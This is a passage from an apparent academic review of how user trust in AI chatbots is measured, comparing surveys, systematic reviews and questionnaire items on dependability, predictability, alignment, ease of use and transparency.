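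Several of these items are close to the named elements, but the researchers treated all seven as measures of one latent construct, trust. The items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.876, so people who rated one highly tended to rate the others highly, which makes it reasonable to average them. This does not show that trust has only one part, because the study did not compare this model with one that had several parts. With only one item on transparency, it could hardly have done so.

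The wording would have made the elements hard to separate anyway. One item asked whether ChatGPT was reliable in providing "consistent and dependable information", which combines predictability with dependability.

The average ratings were also similar, from 3.10 to 3.27. The highest was for keeping confidential information secure, which ordinary users can hardly check. So people may have been reporting an overall good impression of ChatGPT rather than making seven separate judgements.

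In Choudhury and Shamszare's survey, trust accounted for 50.5 per cent of the variation in people's intention to use ChatGPT, but trust and intention together accounted for only 9.8 per cent of the variation in how often they used it. The first figure is high partly because the questions about trust and intention overlap. Choudhury and Shamszare define trust as willingness to take chances on ChatGPT's recommendations, and one of their three items for intention was about willingness to make decisions based on those recommendations.

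There are also reasons why the second figure might be low. The study measured use with one question about frequency, with answers from once a month to almost every day. This is a poor measure of reliance because it doesn't record whether anyone followed ChatGPT's advice. A third of the respondents mainly used ChatGPT for entertainment, which people can do often without trusting it at all. The sample also did not include people who distrusted ChatGPT so much that they never used it.

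The survey respondents' top three reasons for using ChatGPT were ease of use, usefulness and accessibility. Of the eight reasons, trustworthiness ranked fourth and transparency last. Ease of use may therefore matter a great deal to whether people use a chatbot, as Davis's technology acceptance model predicts, even if it matters less to whether they trust it.

### A borrowed list of seven

Bouyzourn and Birch write that the seven elements in their survey of Edinburgh students come from a framework by Choudhury and Shamszare, but Choudhury and Shamszare's paper contains no such framework. It uses seven items to measure one construct, and none of them is about ease of use, human-likeness or reputation.

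The list is much closer to the one in the Norwegian study. Six of the seven names are the same, and transparency replaces propensity to trust technology. Bouyzourn and Birch cite Nordheim and colleagues, but for a different point. Transparency is one of the items in the American survey, so Bouyzourn and Birch may have mixed up the two lists, which both have seven entries.

The mistake matters because the two studies use the list differently. Nordheim and colleagues chose seven factors that might affect trust in a customer-service chatbot, and they assigned some of these to the user or the surroundings rather than to the chatbot. The Edinburgh study treats all seven as dimensions of trust. Nordheim and colleagues treat trust as having one dimension, so a reader who follows the citation won't find out why trust in ChatGPT should have seven.

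The results of the two studies are below. An asterisk marks a statistically significant regression coefficient.

| Predictor | Norwegian customers: regression (β) | Edinburgh students: correlation with trust | Edinburgh students: regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.31* | 0.551 | 0.34* |
| Risk | −0.17* | 0.436 | 0.19* |
| Human-likeness | 0.17 | 0.135 | −0.01 |
| Ease of use | 0.13 | 0.437 | 0.12 |
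| Predictability | 0.12 | 0.286 | 0.03 |
| Reputation | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.01 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.18* | not measured | not measured |
| Transparency | not measured | 0.443 | 0.15 |

The Norwegian regression coefficients are in standard deviations and the Edinburgh ones are in points on a five-point scale, so 0.34 and 0.31 cannot be compared directly. The order within each column is more informative. Expertise comes first in both, and reputation contributes almost nothing in either.

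The Edinburgh model accounted for 43.9 per cent of the variation in trust, and only expertise and risk were statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports "secondary effects" for ease of use and transparency, but their coefficients of 0.12 and 0.15 could easily be due to chance in a sample of 115 students. Two-thirds of the students were studying computer science, so the results of even a larger survey of similar students might not apply to most ChatGPT users.

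Bouyzourn and Birch also describe predictability as the second strongest correlate of trust, after expertise, but in their figures it comes fifth of seven, behind expertise, transparency, ease of use and risk. The interviews may have made it seem more important. Tom, an undergraduate in computer science, said of ChatGPT, "If it gives more consistent answers, you can trust it better." Ishaan, a postgraduate, called it predictable when he could expect a certain quality of output. But Ishaan wanted good answers every time, which is at least as much dependability as predictability. Researchers whose questionnaires cover only consistency could miss this concern with quality.

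### How risk became ethical alignment

In the Norwegian questionnaire, risk meant the chance that something would go wrong for the user. The items asked whether people felt vulnerable or unsafe, needed to be cautious, or could face negative consequences from using the chatbot. Users who rated the risk higher tended to trust the chatbot less.

Bouyzourn and Birch kept the name but framed risk as ethical compliance, so a higher score is better and the coefficient is positive. Without this reframing, a positive coefficient would mean that students trusted ChatGPT more the riskier they thought it was. In interpreting the result, they go further and write that it underscores the importance of "ethical alignment".

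Users' beliefs about a chatbot's ethical compliance are different from their beliefs about its risk. A student might think that ChatGPT is fair and respects privacy, but still see a high risk in submitting an essay with an invented reference. Another might object strongly to how companies collect writing to train chatbots, but see no risk in asking for a synonym.

Neither belief is the same as perceived alignment with the user's own goals and values. The Edinburgh result is therefore some evidence that students' ethical judgements are associated with their trust, but the paper's use of the word "alignment" does not make the result evidence about alignment.

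### Transparency and understanding in the Edinburgh survey

Students who considered ChatGPT transparent tended to trust it more. However, students who said they understood how large language models work trusted it slightly less than the others, averaging 3.06 out of 5 compared with 3.35. This difference was only just significant, but it does not fit the idea that transparency increases trust by helping people understand the system.

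The two results make more sense if the transparency ratings did not measure understanding. Students who said they understood language models rated ChatGPT as no more transparent than other students did. Perhaps some students rated it highly because its answers were clear. Those who know that a language model can fluently explain something false may be less impressed by clear answers.

In the interviews, students asked for more specific kinds of transparency. One wanted ChatGPT to provide its reasoning or references, and another complained that little information was available about its training data. A third said an imperfect answer would damage her trust less if she understood the process. Her comment suggests that transparency might matter most after a mistake, which a survey asking everyone for one overall rating cannot test.

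Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it higher ratings for expertise, predictability, risk, ease of use and transparency than those who used it less. The difference was clearest for ease of use. Practice may make a chatbot easier to use, but people who find it easy are also more likely to keep using it. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these effects.

The overall trust rating is also hard to interpret because it isn't simply an average of trust in different tasks. On average, students trusted ChatGPT most for summarising, but their trust in it for that task had almost no correlation with overall trust (−0.042). They trusted it least for finding sources, which had the highest correlation (0.312). Bouyzourn and Birch attribute this to automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated systems. A simpler explanation is that most students distrusted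 ChatGPT's references, and the few who trusted it even for those probably trusted it more in general.

### Warmth as a form of alignment

The Norwegian and Edinburgh studies provide very little evidence about whether users think a chatbot is on their side. A much larger survey from China, *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), addresses this more directly. Yugang Li and colleagues surveyed 2,187 adults aged 18 to 60, with a sample matched to the population by region, age and sex. They tested nineteen possible influences on trust in AI, more than any earlier study they knew of.

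Warmth had the strongest correlation with trust, at 0.63, followed by competence at 0.60. Warmth here means seeming to intend to act in someone's interests, rather than friendliness, so it is close to benevolence and fairly close to alignment. Warmth and competence together accounted for 47.3 per cent of the variation in trust, compared with 56.6 per cent for all nineteen influences. Competence also went with a larger increase in trust among people who saw AI as warm. This seems reasonable, since competence is only reassuring if the system is trying to do the right task.

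The researchers then used a statistical procedure to select the most useful predictors one at a time. Of the nine it selected, the third, after warmth and competence, was robustness, which the researchers connect with reliable products and repeatable results. This seems to give predictability more support than the chatbot surveys do, but robustness combines predictability with dependability, so the result can't show which of the two made it a useful predictor.

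Transparency was not among the nine. Its link with trust went partly through competence and more strongly through warmth. People who thought AI was transparent also tended to think it meant well, and those people trusted it more. If the causes run in that order, transparency may matter partly because people take openness as a sign of good intentions. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the order is an assumption.

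Li and colleagues advise developers to make AI behave more in line with human interests and values, and suggest that solving this "alignment problem" might be the key to trust. However, their evidence is only about how aligned people perceive AI to be.

The survey also asked about AI in general, so one person may have been thinking of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car. Some of its trust items were so extreme that a person who depends on a chatbot every day could still disagree with them, such as "I am willing to allow AI to make all decisions". *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), an experiment specifically on language models, found that competence affected trust far more than warmth did.

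The Chinese survey did not include ease of use among its nineteen influences, so it can't show whether ease of use matters. Surveys are often hard to compare for this reason, because researchers choose questions to suit the theory they start from. For instance, in *Understanding Trust Formation in GPT Services*, Li and Rychkova surveyed 124 people and focused on the social side of trust instead of technology acceptance, the theory that ease of use comes from.

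### Children who built their own chatbots

All these surveys gave people a list of qualities to rate. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) instead had 115 children and teenagers build chatbots and watched what they did. The participants wrote a purpose, a personality and rules for each chatbot, and set four sliders for how confident, transparent, formal and assertive it was. The researchers interviewed the middle-school and high-school students, but relied on software records and teachers' reports for the youngest children.

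Middle-school students made 34 chatbots for hobbies rather than schoolwork. Five were meant to give incorrect answers, and another five to talk nonsense or go off topic. One student, who had made a science chatbot and one meant to give false answers, considered both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

This example shows unusually clearly that a chatbot can rate well on some elements of trust and poorly on others. The false chatbot was predictable, and it was aligned with the student who wanted a joke. Whether it was dependable depends on its job. It was useless as a source of facts, but it worked correctly if its job was to give wrong answers. Questionnaires about dependability usually don't specify the job, so two users with different purposes could give the same chatbot opposite ratings even if they agreed on everything it did.

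Age seemed to affect how students set the sliders, which ran from 1 to 3. Middle-school students set confidence higher than high-school students did (2.62 on average, compared with 2.29) and transparency lower (2.28, compared with 2.59). In interviews, the older students said more about chatbots admitting their limits. The youngest children seemed to judge character. One teacher said they discussed how they couldn't trust a chatbot based on a story character because he had eaten everybody's picnic.

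These comparisons are tentative. The high-school group had only fifteen students, who worked online over six weeks, while the middle-school group attended a two-day camp. Ozturk and colleagues also note that the software shaped what children could express. It had a slider for transparency, for instance, but no setting for privacy.

Students revised their chatbots' rules more than anything else, and several said that clear rules made a chatbot more reliable. That finding is harder to interpret because the researchers had built a hidden mechanism into the software to teach students about false answers. A second AI model graded each chatbot's settings, and if they were vague or inconsistent, the software rewrote the chatbot's replies to make them wrong. One student added a rule telling his chatbot to double-check information and reported that it "helped a lot". The rule may have improved the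 chatbot's answers, or it may have made the settings detailed enough that the software stopped making the answers wrong.

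## Systematic reviews and how their lists compare

Researchers who survey chatbot users choose their list of elements in advance. Systematic reviewers try to avoid relying on such a list by collecting every study that meets a set of published rules and grouping the findings under a few headings. These headings differ a great deal from review to review, partly because the reviewers searched and sorted differently.

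### How reviewers arrive at their headings

In a systematic review, the reviewers usually search databases for articles, decide which ones to include, label what each one found, and group the labels under headings. Researchers call the labels codes and the final set of headings a taxonomy. Many reviewers follow PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines, and publish how many articles they removed at each stage. This makes their work easier to check, but every step still requires judgement.

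Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, looked for empirical studies of what influences users' trust. They arranged their search terms in five groups, and an article had to match at least one term from each. One group was about human–computer interaction, so the search could easily miss a psychologist's study of trust in AI that never mentioned that field. The search found 493 articles published between 2011 and 2021. The reviewers read 67 in full and kept 23.

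Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) searched much more widely for *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*. They found 15,144 articles in five databases and kept 1,156, about fifty times as many as Bach and colleagues kept. They also covered more years, but the search terms and inclusion rules probably explain most of the difference.

Search terms can determine a review's headings. Afroogh and colleagues searched Google Scholar for general phrases such as "trustworthy AI" and for trust together with ten other words: explainability, transparency, interpretability, empathy, privacy, fairness, accountability, safety, accuracy and robustness. They chose these words because they seemed central in a preliminary review. All ten appear in the headings of the finished review. The reviewers did not search for predictability, dependability or ease of use, so it isn't surprising that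 none of these has a heading.

Something similar may have happened in *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?*, a review of 60 studies by Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2023). Their search terms included "technology acceptance model", and an extended version of that model was the most common theory in the studies they reviewed. This may well be true of the field, but a search that names a theory is more likely to find studies that use it than studies that don't.

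Reviewers then have to apply their own rules. Kelly and her colleagues had 5,552 articles after removing duplicates, and the first author cut these to 858 by reading only the titles. Bach and colleagues required articles to be empirical, but three of the 23 they included are literature reviews. One of these, by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley, covers about 150 articles but counts as a single study in Bach and colleagues' totals.

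Reviewers can disagree even more about how to code a finding. Suppose a study finds that students trust a chatbot more when it marks uncertain answers as uncertain. One reviewer might code this as transparency, because the students learn something about the answer. Another might code it as honesty, which is closer to alignment. A third might choose dependability, because the students can tell which answers they can safely use.

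The original studies are often hard to code because they lack a definition or theory of trust. Only seven of the 23 articles in Bach and colleagues' review define trust. Benk and colleagues found that 56 of the 128 most-cited articles in their collection used no theoretical model of trust in AI, and only six based their hypotheses on a theory of trust. *A qualitative systematic review of trust in technology* (Schuetz, Kuai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in information systems research, where inconsistent names for the same idea make findings hard to compare or combine.

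Reviewers who use software also have to rely on judgement. Benk and colleagues describe a 2023 review in which Knickrehm and colleagues used a language model to find 56 topics in the abstracts of 3,356 articles, then sorted the topics into 11 clusters by hand.

### What the main reviews use as headings

Bach and colleagues sort the influences on trust into three groups. Socio-ethical considerations include data protection and who is accountable when a system causes harm. Technical and design features include explanations, correct predictions and human-like behaviour. User characteristics include personality, education, past experience and attitudes towards the system.

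The reviewers conclude that user characteristics dominate, because they count 22 articles under that heading, compared with 12 for technical and design features and 8 for socio-ethical considerations. However, they seem to have counted some articles more than once. Their discussion of user characteristics cites only 16 different articles, and one of them, a study of smart speakers, appears in three of the four subgroups. Sixteen is still the largest total, but it is well short of the 23 articles in the review, and its lead over the other headings is much smaller.

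The user characteristics heading also covers more than users' own traits. Only three articles concern inherent characteristics such as personality and gender. The largest subgroup, with ten articles, is user attitudes, where the reviewers put perceived predictability, ease of use, benevolence and transparency. These are all beliefs about the system. If the reviewers had classified them under the system instead, user characteristics would have lost much of their remaining lead.

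Afroogh and colleagues divide the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical ones (safety, accuracy and robustness) and "axiological", or value-related, ones, which cover ethical and legal matters such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Both groups are standards for judging systems, so they mainly describe trustworthiness, although many of the 329 papers in the review are about users' trust.

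Regona and colleagues review research on high-stakes uses of AI. They find that researchers consistently prioritise transparency and communication, but the reviewers themselves describe reliability, predictability and ethical alignment as the critical determinants of trust as users gain experience.

Benk and colleagues' four themes are about kinds of AI: robots, collaborative systems such as self-driving cars, tools that help people make decisions, and consumer products such as chatbots. They found the themes by analysing which keywords appeared together, and then chose the labels themselves. The themes are useful for seeing who studies what, but they can't be used as a list of the parts of trust.

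In *Trust in AI chatbots*, Ng and Zhang (2025) review 40 articles on chatbots. They group the predictors of trust by whether they relate to the user, the machine, the interaction, social influences or the context. The five elements are beliefs about the machine and about working with it, so they have no obvious place for social influences, such as a friend's recommendation. Ng and Zhang also find that researchers define and measure trust in chatbots inconsistently.

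A 2025 review in the journal *AI & Society* counts how many studies examined each antecedent of trust in AI. Capability comes first with 92, followed by anthropomorphism (human-likeness) with 67. Explainability has 41, ease of use 34 and transparency 32.

Other reviews organise trust by something other than the qualities of a system. *The Architecture of AI-Trust* (Banczyk and Dibbern, 2026) uses 57 studies to identify five bases of trust: cognitive, emotional, moral, institutional and transitive. A student could believe that a chatbot is dependable because they have checked its answers (a cognitive basis) or because their university provides it (an institutional one). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) sorts ideas about well-placed trust by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions. Dependability,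 predictability, alignment, ease of use and transparency would all fall under beliefs. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier review by Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, organises the antecedents of trust around five challenges to it and pays particular attention to how different stakeholders are vulnerable.

### The five elements across the lists

The table compares the reviews that name qualities of AI systems with the two lists from chatbot surveys. For the *AI & Society* review, it covers the twenty most-studied antecedents.

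| Element | Bach and colleagues | Afroogh and colleagues | Regona and colleagues | *AI & Society* review | Nordheim and colleagues | Bouyzourn and Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | Present | Other name: reliability | Other name: reliability | Other name: capability | Other name: expertise | Other name: expertise |
| Predictability | Present | Present, as a minor code | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
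| Alignment | Other name: benevolence | Other name: similar values | Present, as ethical alignment | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ease of use | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Transparency | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present |

Dependability is the only element that appears in every column, though usually under another name. Alignment appears in only three columns, and the term closest to "alignment" refers specifically to ethics.

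Agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it appears, because the lists are not independent. Bach and colleagues cite two studies for a group of beliefs that includes expertise, predictability, reputation, risk and ease of use. Cynthia Corritore and her colleagues wrote one of those studies, and most of the Norwegian list comes from their earlier model. The Edinburgh list closely resembles the Norwegian one. Three of the columns therefore include predictability and ease of use at least partly because of the same small group of researchers.

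The entries for alignment also differ in meaning. Afroogh and colleagues' review lists "alignment problem" as a code under distrust, next to surveillance and the loss of human control, and uses it to mean a danger of advanced AI. The finding closest to alignment as an element of trust is in the discussion of empathy, which reports, without using the word "alignment", that users tend to trust agents with values similar to their own.

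The reviews also leave open how ease of use relates to trust. Kelly and her colleagues treat the two as separate influences on whether people accept AI. Of the 128 articles that Benk and colleagues examined, 14 measured perceived ease of use alongside trust, and 10 measured perceptions such as transparency and explainability alongside trust. The *AI & Society* review lists ease of use both as an antecedent of trust, in 34 studies, and as a consequence of trust, in 9. Both directions are plausible. A chatbot that is hard to use may lose a user's trust, and a user who trusts a chatbot may find it easier to work with because they spend less time checking its answers.

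### Transparency as a design feature or an ethical duty

Bach and colleagues include explanations among technical and design features, but put users' perceptions of transparency under attitudes. The explanations might cover how an algorithm works, how well it performs or which risk factors led to a prediction. Afroogh and colleagues call transparency a fundamental ethical principle and discuss it among the non-technical qualities.

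Treating transparency as a duty to disclose, rather than as a design feature that helps users understand the system, changes what counts as success. Suppose a bank publishes a forty-page document about the data behind its loan chatbot, and no customer opens it. The bank may have fulfilled its duty to disclose, but the document hasn't helped any customer understand the chatbot. A one-line explanation of why the chatbot turned down an application would help the customer more, but it probably wouldn't satisfy a regulator who wanted to check the system for discrimination.

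Afroogh and colleagues recognise this problem. They cite work that distinguishes the needs of developers, regulators, deployers, users and society, and they warn that the right amount of detail can vary even within a single group. They also insist that transparency, explainability and interpretability differ, although they discuss all three under one heading.

The two approaches can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. Afroogh and colleagues cite evidence that transparency prevents people from trusting AI too much, whereas an explanation that merely justifies a decision may lead to too much trust. Suppose a chatbot starts showing how often its medical answers are wrong, and users trust it less. A company that added the feature to increase trust would call it a failure. But if the answers really are often wrong, the company has still done its duty, and users' trust is probably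 better calibrated.

### Dependability inside expertise

The *AI & Society* review defines capability as "The system's ability to perform tasks competently and reliably." It attributes this definition to the 1995 theory of trust by Mayer and his colleagues, which uses the term "ability" instead. The definition combines expertise ("competently") with dependability and perhaps predictability ("reliably").

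Expertise and dependability often go together, but a chatbot can have one without the other. A chatbot might explain difficult points of contract law correctly in nine conversations and make up a clause in the tenth. A solicitor could reasonably rate it high for expertise and low for dependability. A single capability score would fall in the middle, and so might the score of a mediocre chatbot that knows little law but never invents any. The solicitor would need to check every clause from the first chatbot, but could use the second for simple questions without much checking.

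The chatbot surveys have the same problem, because expertise in both lists covers most of what dependability means. Their finding that expertise is the strongest predictor of trust therefore has at least two possible explanations. Users may be impressed by how much a chatbot knows, or they may want it to answer their questions correctly.

Bach and colleagues keep reliability separate, but they use "integrity" in an unusual way. In Mayer's theory, integrity means following acceptable values. In the review, a virtual agent such as a chatbot has integrity if it repeatedly completes tasks to the user's satisfaction, which is much closer to dependability. A count of all studies of integrity would therefore combine some about a system's values with others about whether it works.

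### Human-likeness, brand and risk

Human-likeness, reputation and risk are on both chatbot lists and receive considerable attention in the reviews, but they are not among the five elements. Under technical features, Bach and colleagues report that a virtual agent can seem more trustworthy if it smiles, shows interest in the user or speaks in a lower-pitched voice.

Researchers can reasonably leave human-likeness out of a list of elements, because believing that a chatbot seems human is different from believing that it will do its job or serve the user's interests. The first belief may well influence the others, as when a user takes a friendly tone as a sign of good intentions, but that would make it an antecedent of trust rather than an element of it. If researchers omit it, though, they could see a user's rating for alignment rise without finding out that the friendly tone was responsible.

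Reputation, or brand, is similar. Bach and colleagues report that good experiences with a company can lead people to trust its other products, and Afroogh and colleagues mention a company's logo as one cue people use to judge whether a system is trustworthy. A customer might rate a new chatbot as highly dependable before asking it anything, because it belongs to their bank. If the bank then leaked customers' data, the rating could collapse even though the chatbot's answers were as good as before. A questionnaire on the five elements would show that the rating had fallen but not why.

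Risk is harder to leave out because it depends partly on the task. Someone asking a chatbot for the safe dose of a medicine may be much less willing to depend on it than someone asking for a shop's opening hours, even if both hold the same beliefs about the chatbot. Researchers who use the five elements therefore need to record the task or ask about risk separately.

The *AI & Society* review counts 37 studies of privacy risk, more than for ease of use or transparency. Some users might consider privacy when they rate alignment, reasoning that a system that sells their data works against their interests. But none of the five elements mentions privacy, so this depends on whether users think of it.

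### Why a count is not a measure of importance

The *AI & Society* figures show only how many studies looked at each antecedent of trust. The 34 studies of ease of use count equally whether they found a strong effect, a weak one or none. About twice as many studies looked at human-likeness, but this doesn't show that it is twice as important to trust.

The number of papers on an element does not measure how much it affects trust. Afroogh and colleagues' review assigns 53 papers to transparency, explainability and interpretability, and only 22 to safety, accuracy and other technical qualities. Yet it also reports a finding that accuracy influences users' trust more than explainability does, though one finding is not enough to establish which matters more. The paper counts also partly reflect the reviewers' searches, which included all three terms in the first group.

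Counts also depend on how finely reviewers divide their categories. The *AI & Society* review defines explainability as the degree to which users can understand a system's processes and decisions, and transparency as the perceived openness and understandability of its functions and decisions. These definitions overlap so much that another reviewer might have merged the two. If no study examined both, the merged category would include 73 studies, more than human-likeness.

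The same review also lists a near-duplicate of ease of use, effort expectancy, as a separate element with 11 studies. It defines effort expectancy as the effort users expect to need. Kelly and her colleagues describe this as similar to perceived ease of use, and the main difference is which theory of technology acceptance a researcher starts from. Merging the two could raise the count for ease of use from 34 studies to as many as 45.

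Researchers also choose topics for reasons that have little to do with importance. A tested questionnaire for ease of use has existed since 1989, so the topic is easy to add to a survey. Computer scientists who develop ways of explaining a model's output want to test whether the explanations increase trust. Benk and colleagues found that nearly 58 per cent of the articles in their collection came from technology-focused fields, and suggest that growing interest in explainable AI has strengthened this tendency.

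The counts also depend on where researchers work. In the *AI & Society* review, Asia accounts for 19 of the 32 studies of ease of use but only 7 of the 39 studies of explainability, while Europe and North America account for 27 of those 39. Users in Asia may care more about ease of use, or researchers there may prefer theories that include it. If more studies came from Europe, explainability's lead could grow without any change in users' views.

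Citation counts are no better a guide. The most-cited article in Benk and colleagues' collection, with 9,120 citations by May 2023, introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Its creators asked people whether they would trust a model but did not define trust. Most of those citations are probably for the method rather than the article's findings about trust.

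To compare the importance of the elements, reviewers would need a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from different studies. This works only if the studies measured roughly the same things. A meta-analysis of dependability that included some studies of accuracy, some of expertise and some of consistent behaviour would produce a precise average of unlike quantities. The inconsistent names that Schuetz and colleagues complain about therefore make it harder to compare how important the elements are.

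Counts are better suited to finding gaps in research. Regona and colleagues use their review this way when they describe adaptability and affordability as underexplored, which is a claim about research, not about users. Similarly, predictability and alignment are missing from the twenty most-studied antecedents in the *AI & Society* review because researchers have seldom studied them under those names, so the review can't show whether they matter to users.

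## How each element is worded in questionnaires

Reviewers mostly compare the names of elements, but respondents rarely see those names. They rate how much they agree with items such as "The system reacts unpredictably". Two studies can therefore both report on predictability after asking different questions, and the same item can count as competence in one questionnaire and transparency in another.

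### The main instruments

Researchers take many of their items from a few questionnaires. One of the most widely used, by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury (2000), consists of short statements about an automated system, five of them negative ("The system is deceptive"). Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published theirs the same year for intelligent decision aids, programs that advise a person who then makes the decision. The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* reprint both in full.

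Moritz Körber drew on Lee and See's theory of automation and the 1995 theory of trust at work for the questionnaire he presented at an ergonomics congress in 2018. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), which lists the items, two were added after the statistical analysis.

Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed a short scale for explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs) in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and published it again in 2023. Most of its items come from Cahour and Forzy's older questionnaire about cruise control. One comes from Jian's scale ("I am wary of the [tool]") and another from Madsen and Gregor's ("I like using the system for decision making"). These questionnaires therefore agree partly because some of their items were copied from one to another.

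Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe asking 92 people to sort 41 words and phrases about trust into groups of their own choosing. The five resulting groups became the MDMT's subscales. Each item is a word or short phrase, such as "reliable" or "has goodwill".

Siddharth Gulati, Sonia Sousa and David Lamas published a Human-Computer Trust Scale in 2019, which gives more room to risk than the others do.

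| Instrument | Items | Subscales | Made for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | None, though some versions separate trust from distrust | Automated systems |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment | Intelligent decision aids |
| Körber | 19 | Reliability/competence, understandability/predictability, intention of developers, familiarity, propensity to trust, trust in automation | Automated systems |
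| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | None | AI that explains its outputs |
| Gulati and colleagues | 12 | Include risk, benevolence and competence | Interactive technology |
| Malle and Ullman | 20 (16 in the first version) | Reliable, competent, ethical, transparent, benevolent | Robots, but also people and other AI systems |

The names of the questionnaires are easy to confuse. Madsen and Gregor's is also called the Human-Computer Trust Scale, and a "Trust in Automation" scale may be either Körber's or Jian's. Readers have to check the items to know what a study measured.

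### Dependability

Items about dependability differ mainly in how much they demand of the system.

| Item | Instrument | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "The system is dependable" | Jian and colleagues | Whether it fits the user's own idea of "dependable" |
| "I can count on it to be correct all the time" | Hoffman and colleagues | Whether it is ever wrong |
| "The system might make sporadic errors" | Körber | Whether occasional mistakes are possible |

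A user who knows that a chatbot has answered 98 of their 100 questions correctly could strongly agree with Jian's item. They would have to disagree with Hoffman's, however, and agree with Körber's, where agreement lowers the score. The same belief would therefore produce a high score on Jian's item and low scores on the other two.

Strict wording may have lowered one of the ratings in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev, 2026). Five experts rated a chatbot that draws diagrams of business processes, using eight items that closely match Hoffman's. The item about reliably correct results had the lowest average, 1.8 out of 5. The experts had real complaints about the diagrams, so they would probably have rated the chatbot low anyway, but few language models could do well on an item that requires them to be right every time.

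Bonnie Muir's item was less strict: "To what extent can you count on the system to do its job?" Users decide for themselves what the job is, so the pupil who built a chatbot to give false answers could have rated it highly.

Kristin Schaefer's 2013 questionnaire for robots asks respondents what percentage of the time the robot will "be dependable", "be reliable" or "act consistently", rather than how much they agree with a statement. Critics of this format overlook that researchers can compare the estimate with the robot's record to find out whether the user's trust is calibrated, which they can't do with "strongly agree". However, *Metrics for Explainable AI* points out that the format produces some strange questions. It isn't clear what it would mean for a robot to act consistently 60 per cent of the time.

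### Predictability

A system is consistent if it does the same thing in the same circumstances, but whether a user can predict what it will do also depends on the user.

Questionnaire items on predictability can cover the system's consistency or the user's ability to forecast its behavior. Madsen and Gregor have an item on each. "The system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times" covers consistency, and an item beginning "I know what will happen the next time I use the system" covers forecasting. Muir also asked about forecasting: "To what extent can the system's behavior be predicted from moment to moment?" Körber's forecasting item is worded negatively and is about whether it is "difficult to identify" what the system will do next.

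A chatbot can be consistent even when users can't predict what it will say. It might always give the same answer to a question about a rare disease, but a user who had never asked the question wouldn't know what to expect. Users can also have a good idea of what a response will be like when the exact wording varies. Someone who asks for the same cover letter five times will get five different letters, but may know in advance that each will be polite, a little too long and full of praise for the employer.

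Hoffman's item, "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable", could mean either. Predictability is also an odd thing to want from a chatbot, since people mostly ask questions because they don't know the answers, so a respondent might reasonably take "very predictable" as a complaint.

None of the six instruments has a separate subscale for predictability. Madsen and Gregor put consistency under reliability and forecasting under understandability. Körber combines predictability with understandability. Malle and Ullman's reliable subscale consists of "reliable", "predictable", "dependable" and "consistent", according to *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used the second version. The scoring guide to the first version, *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), has "someone you can count on" in place of "dependable". In both versions, researchers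 average predictability and dependability into one score, so comparing the two requires the ratings for individual items.

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a systematic review, found that some papers measure trust only by how predictable the system is. Others ask a single question, such as whether the user trusts the system to assess the fat content of food. Still others measure several beliefs about the system's competence, benevolence and integrity.

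Another problem with Madsen and Gregor's forecasting item is that it ends "because I understand how it behaves", so agreeing with it means agreeing with a reason as well as a forecast. Someone who has used a satnav for ten years may know exactly when it will suggest a U-turn without knowing why, so they couldn't honestly agree with the whole item.

### Alignment

Items close to alignment ask about at least three things: whether someone means well, whether the system is good for society, and whether it fits the user's own goals.

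Researchers differ in whose good intentions they ask about. Körber asks about the developers ("The developers take my well-being seriously"). Malle and Ullman ask about the system, using the words "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill". Jian's scale includes "The system has integrity", which *Metrics for Explainable AI* criticises because nobody has explained how a machine could act with integrity.

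Malle and Ullman let respondents tick "Does Not Fit" instead of giving a rating, so someone who thinks it makes no sense to call a chatbot kind can say so. On most other scales, that person would have to choose a number and might choose a low one, which would look like a belief that the chatbot was unkind. People tick "Does Not Fit" more often for simple robots, especially on the moral subscales.

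Items about effects on society are less common in trust questionnaires. Shuchisnigdha Deb and colleagues included "FAVs will make the roads safer" (FAV means fully autonomous vehicle) in a questionnaire on how pedestrians feel about self-driving vehicles, but they classed this item under attitude and had separate items for trust.

Researchers also mostly treat fit with the user's own goals as something other than trust. In *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, a second paper on their survey of American ChatGPT users, Choudhury and Shamszare (2024) use the item "ChatGPT can help me achieve my goals" to measure performance expectancy, the belief that a system will be useful. They then use performance expectancy to predict trust. Madsen and Gregor's nearest item, "I find the system suitable to my style of decision making", belongs to personal attachment.

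These questions can have opposite answers. A landlord might use a chatbot to find every legal way to keep tenants' deposits. He could agree that it helps him achieve his goals, doubt that it is good for society, and have no opinion about its developers' intentions. If he had to rate the chatbot on "alignment" without further explanation, his answer would depend on which question he thought he was answering. The scale by Hegemann and colleagues avoids much of this confusion because its items are specifically about the user's own values, goals and preferences.

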